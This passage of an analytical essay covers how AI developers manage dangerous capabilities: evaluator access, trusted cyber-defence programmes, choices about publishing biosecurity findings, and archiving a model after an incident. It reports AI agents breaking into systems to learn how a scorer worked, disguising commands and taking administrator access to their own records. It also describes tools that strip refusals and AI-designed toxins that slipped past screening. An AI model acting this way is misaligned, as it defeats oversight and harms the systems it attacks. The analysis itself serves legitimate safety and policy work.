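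Their access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means it helps considerably, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. The middle columns below give the ratings for the two kinds of access in this request, and the last column gives a suggested control.

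| Risk | Questioning the model | Fine-tuning it | A control for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Medium | Keep the weights on the developer's servers and review session logs |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of how it works | Low | Not rated | Share only the information this test needs |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | High | Fine-tune a separate copy |
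| Getting past safeguards | High | High | Agree in advance how to report weaknesses |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | High | Vet the people and require prompt reports of dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Set rules for storing and deleting transcripts |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Require hardware security keys |
| Access that outlasts the work | Medium | High | Make accounts expire and delete the fine-tuned copy |

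Most of these controls come from the RUSI report. Its list of controls has no separate entry for tampering, though the matrix rates that risk high for anyone who can change a model. An evaluator could plant a hidden flaw that later affects every customer. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that no customer will use, most of that risk disappears.

The risk of misuse does not fall in the same way, because the evaluator is trying to make the copy as dangerous as possible and has permission to query it. In this case, the developer should probably put more effort into vetting and supervising evaluators than into preventing theft of the weights, which evaluators never receive. It could also let evaluators query the model first and permit fine-tuning only if the answers are inconclusive.

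Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and expect developers to adjust them. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators receive, supported the project. The matrix mainly covers harm by people, deliberate or accidental, so it would have done little to help anticipate the sandbox failures at evaluation partners described earlier.

### Too little time and too few requests

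Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even their lowest access level, AL1, includes 20 working days, so these evaluations fell short of it however much of the model the testers could see.

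In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely has time to design a test for the new model or repeat one that went wrong. Deeper access can make up for some of the lack of time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs. Extra documents help less because they take time to read.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 200 hacking tasks ten times each, at 2 million tokens a run, for a total of 4 billion tokens. If the evaluator's share of the connection is 500,000 tokens a minute, the test takes more than five and a half days without a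 pause, so a one-week evaluation leaves less than a day and a half to fix mistakes.

Money is also a constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a test in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

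Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to "stay on their good side". An evaluator who complains about a short deadline may worry about being left out next time. That risk makes the public complaints more credible, but it also suggests that other evaluators may be keeping quiet.

Developers have reasons to limit how long evaluators get. Longer evaluations take up staff and can delay a release, and if the developer is still changing the model, evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release is too late, because a capable model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Starting earlier would give evaluators more time, but they would need access to unfinished models, which developers guard more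 closely.

### How a defender gets trusted access

Trusted access means giving vetted users capabilities that a developer withholds from the public. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products.

To get access, individuals and governments first fill out their own forms, while a company's administrator must apply through OpenAI's products. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security experience, their planned work and the account they will use. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the purpose, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a product or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

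Individuals must also secure their accounts and prove who they are. OpenAI requires a paid plan, at least two secure ways to sign in, and a physical security key, which a thief can't steal over the internet. It set a deadline of 1 October 2026 for people who already had access to meet these requirements or lose it. The checks make it harder to use a false name or someone else's account, but they are less useful against a real security professional with bad intentions.

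Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. The company's administrators then choose which employees or projects get access. On newer models, users must also switch on the reduced refusals, which are off by default.

Of the two tiers, Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders and covers tasks such as reviewing code, studying malicious software and responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. The rules for particular models at the end of November 2026 were as follows.

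| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
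| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI monitors how approved customers use the models and watches its strongest cyber model more closely. Customers must use approved internet addresses to send requests to GPT-6 Cyber from their own software. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a CyberScoop report, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

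Monitoring can make defenders uneasy because their requests may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems. Some customers therefore want OpenAI to keep no record of their data. Daybreak approval does not include a no-retention arrangement, and customers who have one must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

The last step is to withdraw access. OpenAI can do this, as it threatened to in October, and a company can remove an employee who changes jobs. Former users keep any exploits the model has already written, so the initial checks and monitoring matter more than the ability to close an account.

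### What the two tiers change

The Blue and Red tiers differ in the same way as safeguards-off tests and helpful-only models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the outside filters that screen cybersecurity requests but leaves the model's training unchanged. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to refuse less and do better at some specialised tasks.

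OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or linking several exploits together. Sol answered 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. Cyber answered 95.0%. The figures don't show how often Blue users are refused when reviewing code or handling a break-in, the tasks OpenAI designed Blue for.

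OpenAI has been more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Daybreak customers got the model on 3 September, ahead of a wider release. At first only Red customers could use it with reduced refusals, and OpenAI said it was working on extending this to Blue. By 30 November it had extended this only to Blue users in organisations that also had Red approval. A small firm with only Blue approval still had the same safeguards on Astra as the general public.

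OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduces a model trained to find flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI rates this model Critical too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports the company's test results. Without extra instructions, the model avoided exploiting services outside its permitted scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a drop from about 551 violations to 7 in every 10,000 tests. This is an important improvement after the summer's break-ins, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and customers' networks are likely to be messier.

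### Project Glasswing and Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The project had about 50 partners by late May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

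Anthropic later offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. This is closer to OpenAI's approach with Astra, which the public can use with full safeguards. OpenAI also trains models specifically for hacking work, and it accepts applications from individuals. It says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic's figure counts organisations rather than people, so the two figures don't show which programme reaches more defenders.

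The companies also describe their aims differently. OpenAI writes of "democratizing access" and wants trusted defenders everywhere to have strong models before attackers use AI on a large scale. Anthropic also wants to provide wide access safely, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it plans to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, repairing them and distributing the repairs.

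### Do repairs keep pace with discoveries?

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company said that progress on security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can check, report and repair them.

By the same date, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97, about 6%. They had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical, or 14%, which suggests that they were dealing with the worst ones first. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the fixes.

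The programme was probably doing better than it looks from these numbers, because it was only six weeks old and security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The 97 also excludes any flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. Still, comparing the 97 with the 10,000 discoveries shows that repairs were falling behind. If a programme finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 200, the backlog grows by 800 a month, and a better model makes it grow faster. The backlog is also dangerous to hold, because anyone who stole it would have a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software.

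Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The number of flaws Mythos found can't settle that, because it doesn't show what another model would have found in the same code with the same effort.

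VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the dates in it did not show when each finding became public. VulnCheck still considers AI tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws. Its criticism therefore casts doubt on Anthropic's totals and dates more than on the model's ability to find real flaws.

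OpenAI's best-supported example is a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google repaired it and gave it a public identification number, so outsiders can confirm that it existed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Cyber found this flaw and a second one, and that attackers could have combined the two. OpenAI also claimed to have found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. It didn't name the system, which makes the claim harder to check, but naming it before the repairs were ready could have helped attackers.

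The claims for GPT-6 Cyber are larger. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that, according to OpenAI, Mozilla classed as high severity. It also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. That may be far below the prices EquiStamp faced, but EquiStamp needed unpublished flaws, and some of the Linux flaws may already have been known.

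Accounts of the Linux repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA says that software owners had patched every flaw OpenAI announced. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches, and that other repairs were still in progress. ETV Bharat's account is more specific and seems more plausible, given how slowly repairs followed the Glasswing findings.

Including a suggested patch with each report should speed up repairs, but a maintainer still has to check that the patch works and doesn't break anything else. OpenAI says it is devoting significant computing power to finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. Patch the Planet, its partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, has the same aim. Users still have to install a patch after it is published, and many had not installed the one available when WannaCry struck.

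The number of flaws found is thus a poor measure of benefit. A better one would be the number of serious flaws users removed from their systems before an attacker could have found them, but neither company has published that figure.

### Who counts as a defender?

Supporters of restricted release argue that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic expects that other developers may release similarly capable models without safeguards against misuse, which would make attacks more frequent and less predictable. Software makers who use a restricted model now can repair flaws before that happens. The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly they make repairs. If attackers get a comparable model in six months, they can still exploit a flaw whose repair takes nine months to write and install.

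The head start also goes to only some defenders. Glasswing's first named partners were mostly very large American companies, and even after the expansion the project had members in only a small share of the world's countries. Organisations outside the programmes still benefit when partners repair shared software, since a repair to Firefox protects users everywhere. But a hospital in a country with no partners may depend on a local supplier's software, which nobody in Glasswing has examined. It may also have set up sound software badly, which a patch from a large company won't correct.

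One reply is that security companies can pass the benefits on to their customers. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI lets approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their own products. A small business could then get protection without applying for access itself. It would have to afford those products, though, and would get only what the security company chose to offer.

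Another reply is that every additional user makes misuse more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting someone misuse its access, and these chances are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 39%. With 200 it is 87%, and with 2,000 it is practically certain. The danger is real, since contractors have already obtained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. A developer that wants to reach small organisations therefore has to plan for some misuse and limit how much damage one account can do.

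Defenders who are given access may still find the tools too limited. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. OpenAI would only partly answer this complaint by arguing that those models are weaker than its own and that defenders can download them too, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. When defenders need to prove that a flaw is exploitable, a weaker model that attempts the task is more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

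The companies also decide who qualifies. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is reasonable if places are scarce but favours organisations that are already important. Independent researchers can't apply for Red. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in pleasing large customers, and a rejected applicant may suspect that this influenced the decision even if it didn't.

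It makes sense for developers to decide who gets access, because they have the usage records needed to spot abuse. Governments could vet applicants instead, but each would probably favour its own companies. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access, so there is no obvious neutral body to do the vetting. Developers could still publish how many applicants they reject and why, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. They could also approve national emergency response teams in advance, including those of countries with no large technology companies, because an organisation under attack can't wait for a review.

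## Publishing findings, datasets and methods

A developer can't take back a published paper the way it can close a defender's account, because copies stay online. Attackers can also read the paper on the same day as defenders. But if a research programme publishes nothing, software makers can't repair flaws they haven't heard of, and outsiders can't check the programme's claims.

### What readers need and what attackers want

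Readers of a paper about a dangerous capability need different things from it. A policymaker needs to know that a weakness exists, how serious it is and whether anyone has fixed it. The company responsible for the system needs enough detail to reproduce the failure and test a fix. Scientists checking the result need the data and methods. An attacker mostly wants something that works, such as a finished exploit or a list of the attempts that succeeded.

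Authors can usually disclose that a weakness exists and how serious it is. Whether to release the data and code is a harder decision, because the material scientists need to check a result may also save an attacker weeks of work. For each item, authors can consider how much it would add to what an attacker could already do, and what readers couldn't check without it. The MegaSyn researchers withheld their molecules, and readers could understand the warning without them. FireEye published ways to recognise its stolen tools, which helped defenders without releasing the tools themselves.

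| Choice | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Anyone can check the work and build defences from it | Attackers get everything, and nobody can recall it |
| Delay until a fix exists | Defenders can make repairs before attackers learn of the flaw | People stay exposed without knowing it, and an attacker may find the flaw anyway |
| Redact | The public gets the finding without the most hazardous details | Readers can't check the missing parts or tell why they are missing |
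| Share by tier | Vetted researchers can check the full work | Someone has to vet applicants for years, and any recipient could leak the material |
| Withhold | Attackers learn nothing from it | Outsiders have to trust the authors, and others may repeat the same mistake |

Delay makes most sense when someone can repair the flaw. A DNA supplier can update its software within weeks, but no update will reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For such a model, the useful time to delay is before release. Authors can also combine these choices, as Microsoft did in its Paraphrase Project.

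### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and germs. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could get a dangerous order past this check. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available protein-design tools to create thousands of versions of ricin, a plant toxin, that might still work like the original but that the software would not recognize. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, two leading suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested these versions, and their filters did not detect them.

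The researchers told a small group of people, including US government officials, about the problem and worked on it in confidence for ten months. They expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 rewritten versions. The team ran these through four screening tools, and again after the makers had repaired the tools.

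Before the repairs, the tools caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the rewritten ones. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired tools caught an average of 97% of the rewritten versions judged most likely to work. The miss rate of about 3% that Science News gives for variants in general applies only to those versions.

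The 97% figure therefore depends on computer predictions of which proteins would work, because nobody made the proteins. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead, and suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to keep a protein working while also getting it past the repaired software.

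In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the repaired software a harder test. Two of the four screening tools did well without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want new software that predicts what a protein does, but none was ready for use when they wrote.

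### Two years of deciding what to say

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that the major screening companies had repaired the flaw within a week or two. He presumably meant the ricin versions, since the wider repairs took longer. The team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish. The DNA suppliers' industry consortium heard about the flaw and the repairs in about July 2024, and the team released a cautious preprint to the public that December. The journal Science published the full paper in October 2025.

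Experts gave the team contradictory advice. Some said that nobody could build defences without the details, while others said that the worst outcomes were so bad that the team should never publish the details. James Diggans of Twist said at a workshop that the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

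EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein models, had an easier time with its outside reviewers. Nick Sofroniew of the company thought this might be because it had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. A research programme could do the same by requiring reviewers who want a passage removed to say who could misuse it and how. It could also give one person or committee the final decision, so that a single objection doesn't automatically get a passage removed.

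The delay also meant that the design tools tested in the paper were two years old by the time it came out, Diggans said. He would like someone to repeat the study every six months, which would be impossible if each round took two years to clear for publication.

The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that the journal *Science* rejected the first, cautious submission because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce. The team then restored much of the missing information and proposed tiered access for the rest. It gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva.

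Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, explained the three tiers in the podcast. The lowest contains the rewritten protein sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the highest contains the code. The record is more sensitive than the sequences because it shows which versions escape detection. If a tool misses 3 in every 100 versions, someone choosing at random would nearly always set off an alarm, but someone with the record could choose one of the three. A company repairing its software needs the same record to see what the software still misses.

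Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. The scheme also has rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. The Paraphrase team provided an endowment to pay for the scheme, so it doesn't depend on annual fundraising.

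Few research teams could afford an endowment. The arrangement is also not fully independent, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper and a scientist who doubts the results has to ask her organisation for the data. A leak can be punished under an agreement but not reversed, so the scheme depends heavily on the committee's judgement about applicants.

It is hard to say how much caution was justified. Diggans told NPR that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people trying to misuse this technology may be close to zero. That is a reason to publish more, but the referrals include only orders that someone noticed, and the Paraphrase Project began by finding orders that the software would have missed.

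### Five levels for biological data

The Paraphrase team had to decide about one dataset. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes general rules to apply to new pathogen data before AI developers can train on it. Data would be assigned to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

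| Level | What places data there | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | It could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, logs, download limits, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | It could teach a model how viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Proof of identity, physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
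| BDL-3 | It could teach a model what makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use, work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | It could teach a model how to make potential human pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening of users in advance, the secure environment, the closest tracking |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it. Staff or software check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model in such an environment would be harder because it needs far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers from taking out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since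 the model may have learned the information the controls are meant to protect.

There is some evidence for the proposal's assumption that dangerous abilities come from closely related data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the proposal's authors then trained it further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The experiment supports controlling access to data, because leaving data out protects little if anyone can obtain it and train the model on it.

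The plan also has a weakness, because its new rules would apply only to data that doesn't exist yet, and researchers have already published a great deal of viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the plan places at the higher levels. They say they would have to revise the levels if that works generally.

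Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, suggests that a model might learn something useful about dangerous viruses from data on distantly related organisms, because all living things share ancestors. If so, restricting viral data would achieve little. Nobody knows how far this kind of learning extends, but researchers can test it, and Aharony argues that they should do so before governments set policy. A laboratory could also avoid one country's rules by publishing in another, so Bloomfield and colleagues think the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar.

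Legitimate biologists would bear much of the burden of access controls. NIH already uses committees to control access to human genetic data. These can take months to decide, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from one of its models as a precaution, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model less useful to people developing vaccines. Small laboratories might struggle to pay for a secure environment.

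To address these complaints, Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, and they want Congress to pay for a shared secure environment. They would also lift the restrictions on any germ causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives.

The case for restrictions seems strongest at the top two levels. New measurements of what makes a human virus more dangerous take money and skill to produce, so someone who can't get them may not be able to produce their own. At BDL-1, an attacker can probably find similar data in public, and the rules would affect many more ordinary virologists.

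Governments could also control the models trained on the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a framework that would base users' access to biological AI tools on each tool's risk. The framework comes from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Such controls would still have some effect if the data leaked, unless the developer had already published the model's weights.

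### Releasing models and testing tools

A model organism can be fairly safe to publish if it has a harmful trait but little ability to act on it. In 2025 a group including Edward Turner and Anna Soligo released small models they had trained on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. The models also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The smallest had only half a billion parameters, so other researchers could study it cheaply, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from it.

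Publishing the weights matters here because researchers want to look inside the model for the cause of its behaviour, which they can't do from a description. But a small model may be a poor guide to a large one, so a method that finds a hidden trait in a model with half a billion parameters might fail on one a thousand times bigger.

OpenAI withheld the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible. Their capabilities made them hazardous, and most readers needed only the test scores. The scores were supposed to show how dangerous the model could become, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI tried hard enough to find out. A developer can partly solve this by letting an outside evaluator query the withheld model.

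Deciding whether to release a large model organism, such as the one Anthropic trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, is harder. That model had a harmful trait and considerable ability, so the small models are a poor precedent for releasing it. A description of the training may be enough for another large developer to repeat the experiment, but not for a university group without the computing power.

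Releasing testing tools raises similar questions. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software, released by FAR.AI, that removes an open-weight model's refusals and measures the effect. The toolkit scores a model by multiplying the share of hazardous questions the model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. For example, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the requests scores 0.07. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 90% and doesn't change its accuracy, it scores 0.63. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.56.

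The researchers tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size. Larger models knew more about hazardous biology, and removing their refusals made all of the models comply much more often. A developer that tested only the released versions could therefore become falsely reassured as its models grew. As with other written tests, though, a high score doesn't show that the model would help someone build a weapon.

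FAR.AI argues for releasing the toolkit because developers and policymakers need a standard, repeatable way to see how fragile refusals are. Without one, each developer can choose a weak attack and report that its safeguards held. Dombrowski and colleagues point to image recognition research, where a standard set of attacks encouraged people to build sturdier systems. Open code also lets a small developer run the test before releasing a model, while it can still act on the result.

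The objection is that the same software gives anyone a model that complies with dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues themselves warn that the abilities it exposes could be useful to malicious actors. Others had already published the methods, but a tested package that collects them saves users time and requires less skill. Alexanian gave much the same reason for restricting the Paraphrase code, which the team had also built from freely available tools.

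I think the difference between the two decisions is defensible. When FAR.AI released its toolkit, removing refusals was already common, and people have since shared thousands of altered models that an attacker can download. Few people were rewriting toxins to test DNA screening, so the finished code would have added more to what an attacker could do. The argument for FAR.AI's release would be much weaker if its toolkit defeated a new safeguard that other methods couldn't. In that case, it would make sense to publish the measuring software, tell the safeguard's developer about the weakness, and share the attack only with vetted testers.

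Publishing a test can also make it less useful. If its questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen them before. This happened at Anthropic with some evaluations, according to The Next Web. Developers therefore have a reason to keep even some harmless questions private.

### The incident Anthropic left out

Companies also make these choices when they report on their own safety. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft. The model could read internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and found the section it covered candid and largely faithful.

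The review also criticised the draft, and Anthropic published the criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the review considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The review argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of the other criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it released the report without the incident.

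Mythos 5 was reviewing its own developer's account of its own family of models, a conflict of interest noted in the review. Its review is not a substitute for an outside one. Still, Anthropic could have left the criticism out, and a company gains little by publishing a complaint about its own secrecy unless it thinks the complaint has some merit.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redaction, such as protecting an unrepaired weakness or another company's confidential information. The full account may also have been embarrassing. Readers can't tell which, and they can't judge whether the incident is consistent with the report's conclusion that the risk from misbehaving models is low. Other developers can't check their own systems for the same problem.

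An abstract account could have given the type of task, what the model did, whether it caused harm, how staff noticed and whether they had fixed the cause. Anthropic gave a similar account elsewhere in the same report, of the faulty setting on its feedback platforms. Other developers can learn from that explanation what to look for, and it is of little use to an attacker now that Anthropic has fixed the setting.

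If even an abstract account would be dangerous, a developer can publish a reason for each redaction, such as "unrepaired weakness" or "another company's information", and a date for reconsidering it. It can also let an outsider read the full text and say publicly whether the reasons are sound. METR already has that right in its investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic could extend it to the risk reports.

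## Retiring a dangerous model and proving it is gone

A dangerous model is often still around after the project that needed it ends. When the tests finish, a newer model replaces it, or an incident forces a shutdown, the developer has to decide what to do with the weights. Keeping a one-terabyte file costs roughly $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices, so storage costs won't force a decision, and a developer that never makes one will probably keep everything.

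| Choice | Who can run the model | What researchers can still learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued use | Approved staff and evaluators | Anything the model can show them | Theft, misuse, escape during a test |
| Restricted storage | Nobody, until an administrator restores it | The same, after restoring it | Theft, especially by an administrator |
| Encrypted archive | Nobody, until the key holders unlock it | The same, after unlocking it | Theft of both file and key, or loss of the key |
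| Deletion | Nobody | Only what the records show | A forgotten copy survives, or someone rebuilds the model |

### Evidence that only the model can supply

OpenAI had to make this choice in July 2026 for the internal research model that did most of the attacking in the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It moved the saved versions of the model's family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access, but did not say it would delete the model.

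METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how closing the model limited the investigation of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 95% of the agents in the attack were running the internal model, but the investigators could not query it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

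The records left important questions open, including why the agents broke in. OpenAI first said that they did it to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. With access to the model, researchers could restart the runs, tell the agents exactly how the scorer worked, and see whether they still attacked. Anthropic learned a good deal about Mythos 5 this way.

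Records can also be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands, though only in small experiments. Before OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered many messages, but could not rule it out.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for investigating harmful actions further, because the action alone doesn't show why a model acted, and the right repair depends on the reason. A simple filter may be enough for a model that made an innocent mistake, but a model that was deliberately evading its developer would find a way around it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of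 misbehaviour by agents from major developers. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Closing the model to everyone was sensible in July, when OpenAI was still finding copies of related models and ways out of its sandboxes. But the case for keeping an archive weakens the longer it stays shut, because the weights remain a target and nobody learns anything from them. OpenAI could let named investigators run the model on an isolated machine for a fixed period, then decide whether it still needs the weights. In its technical report, OpenAI allows for bringing models back for particular tasks under restrictions, but doesn't say whether it plans to do this for outside investigators.

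### How long to keep a model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same promise for models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward".

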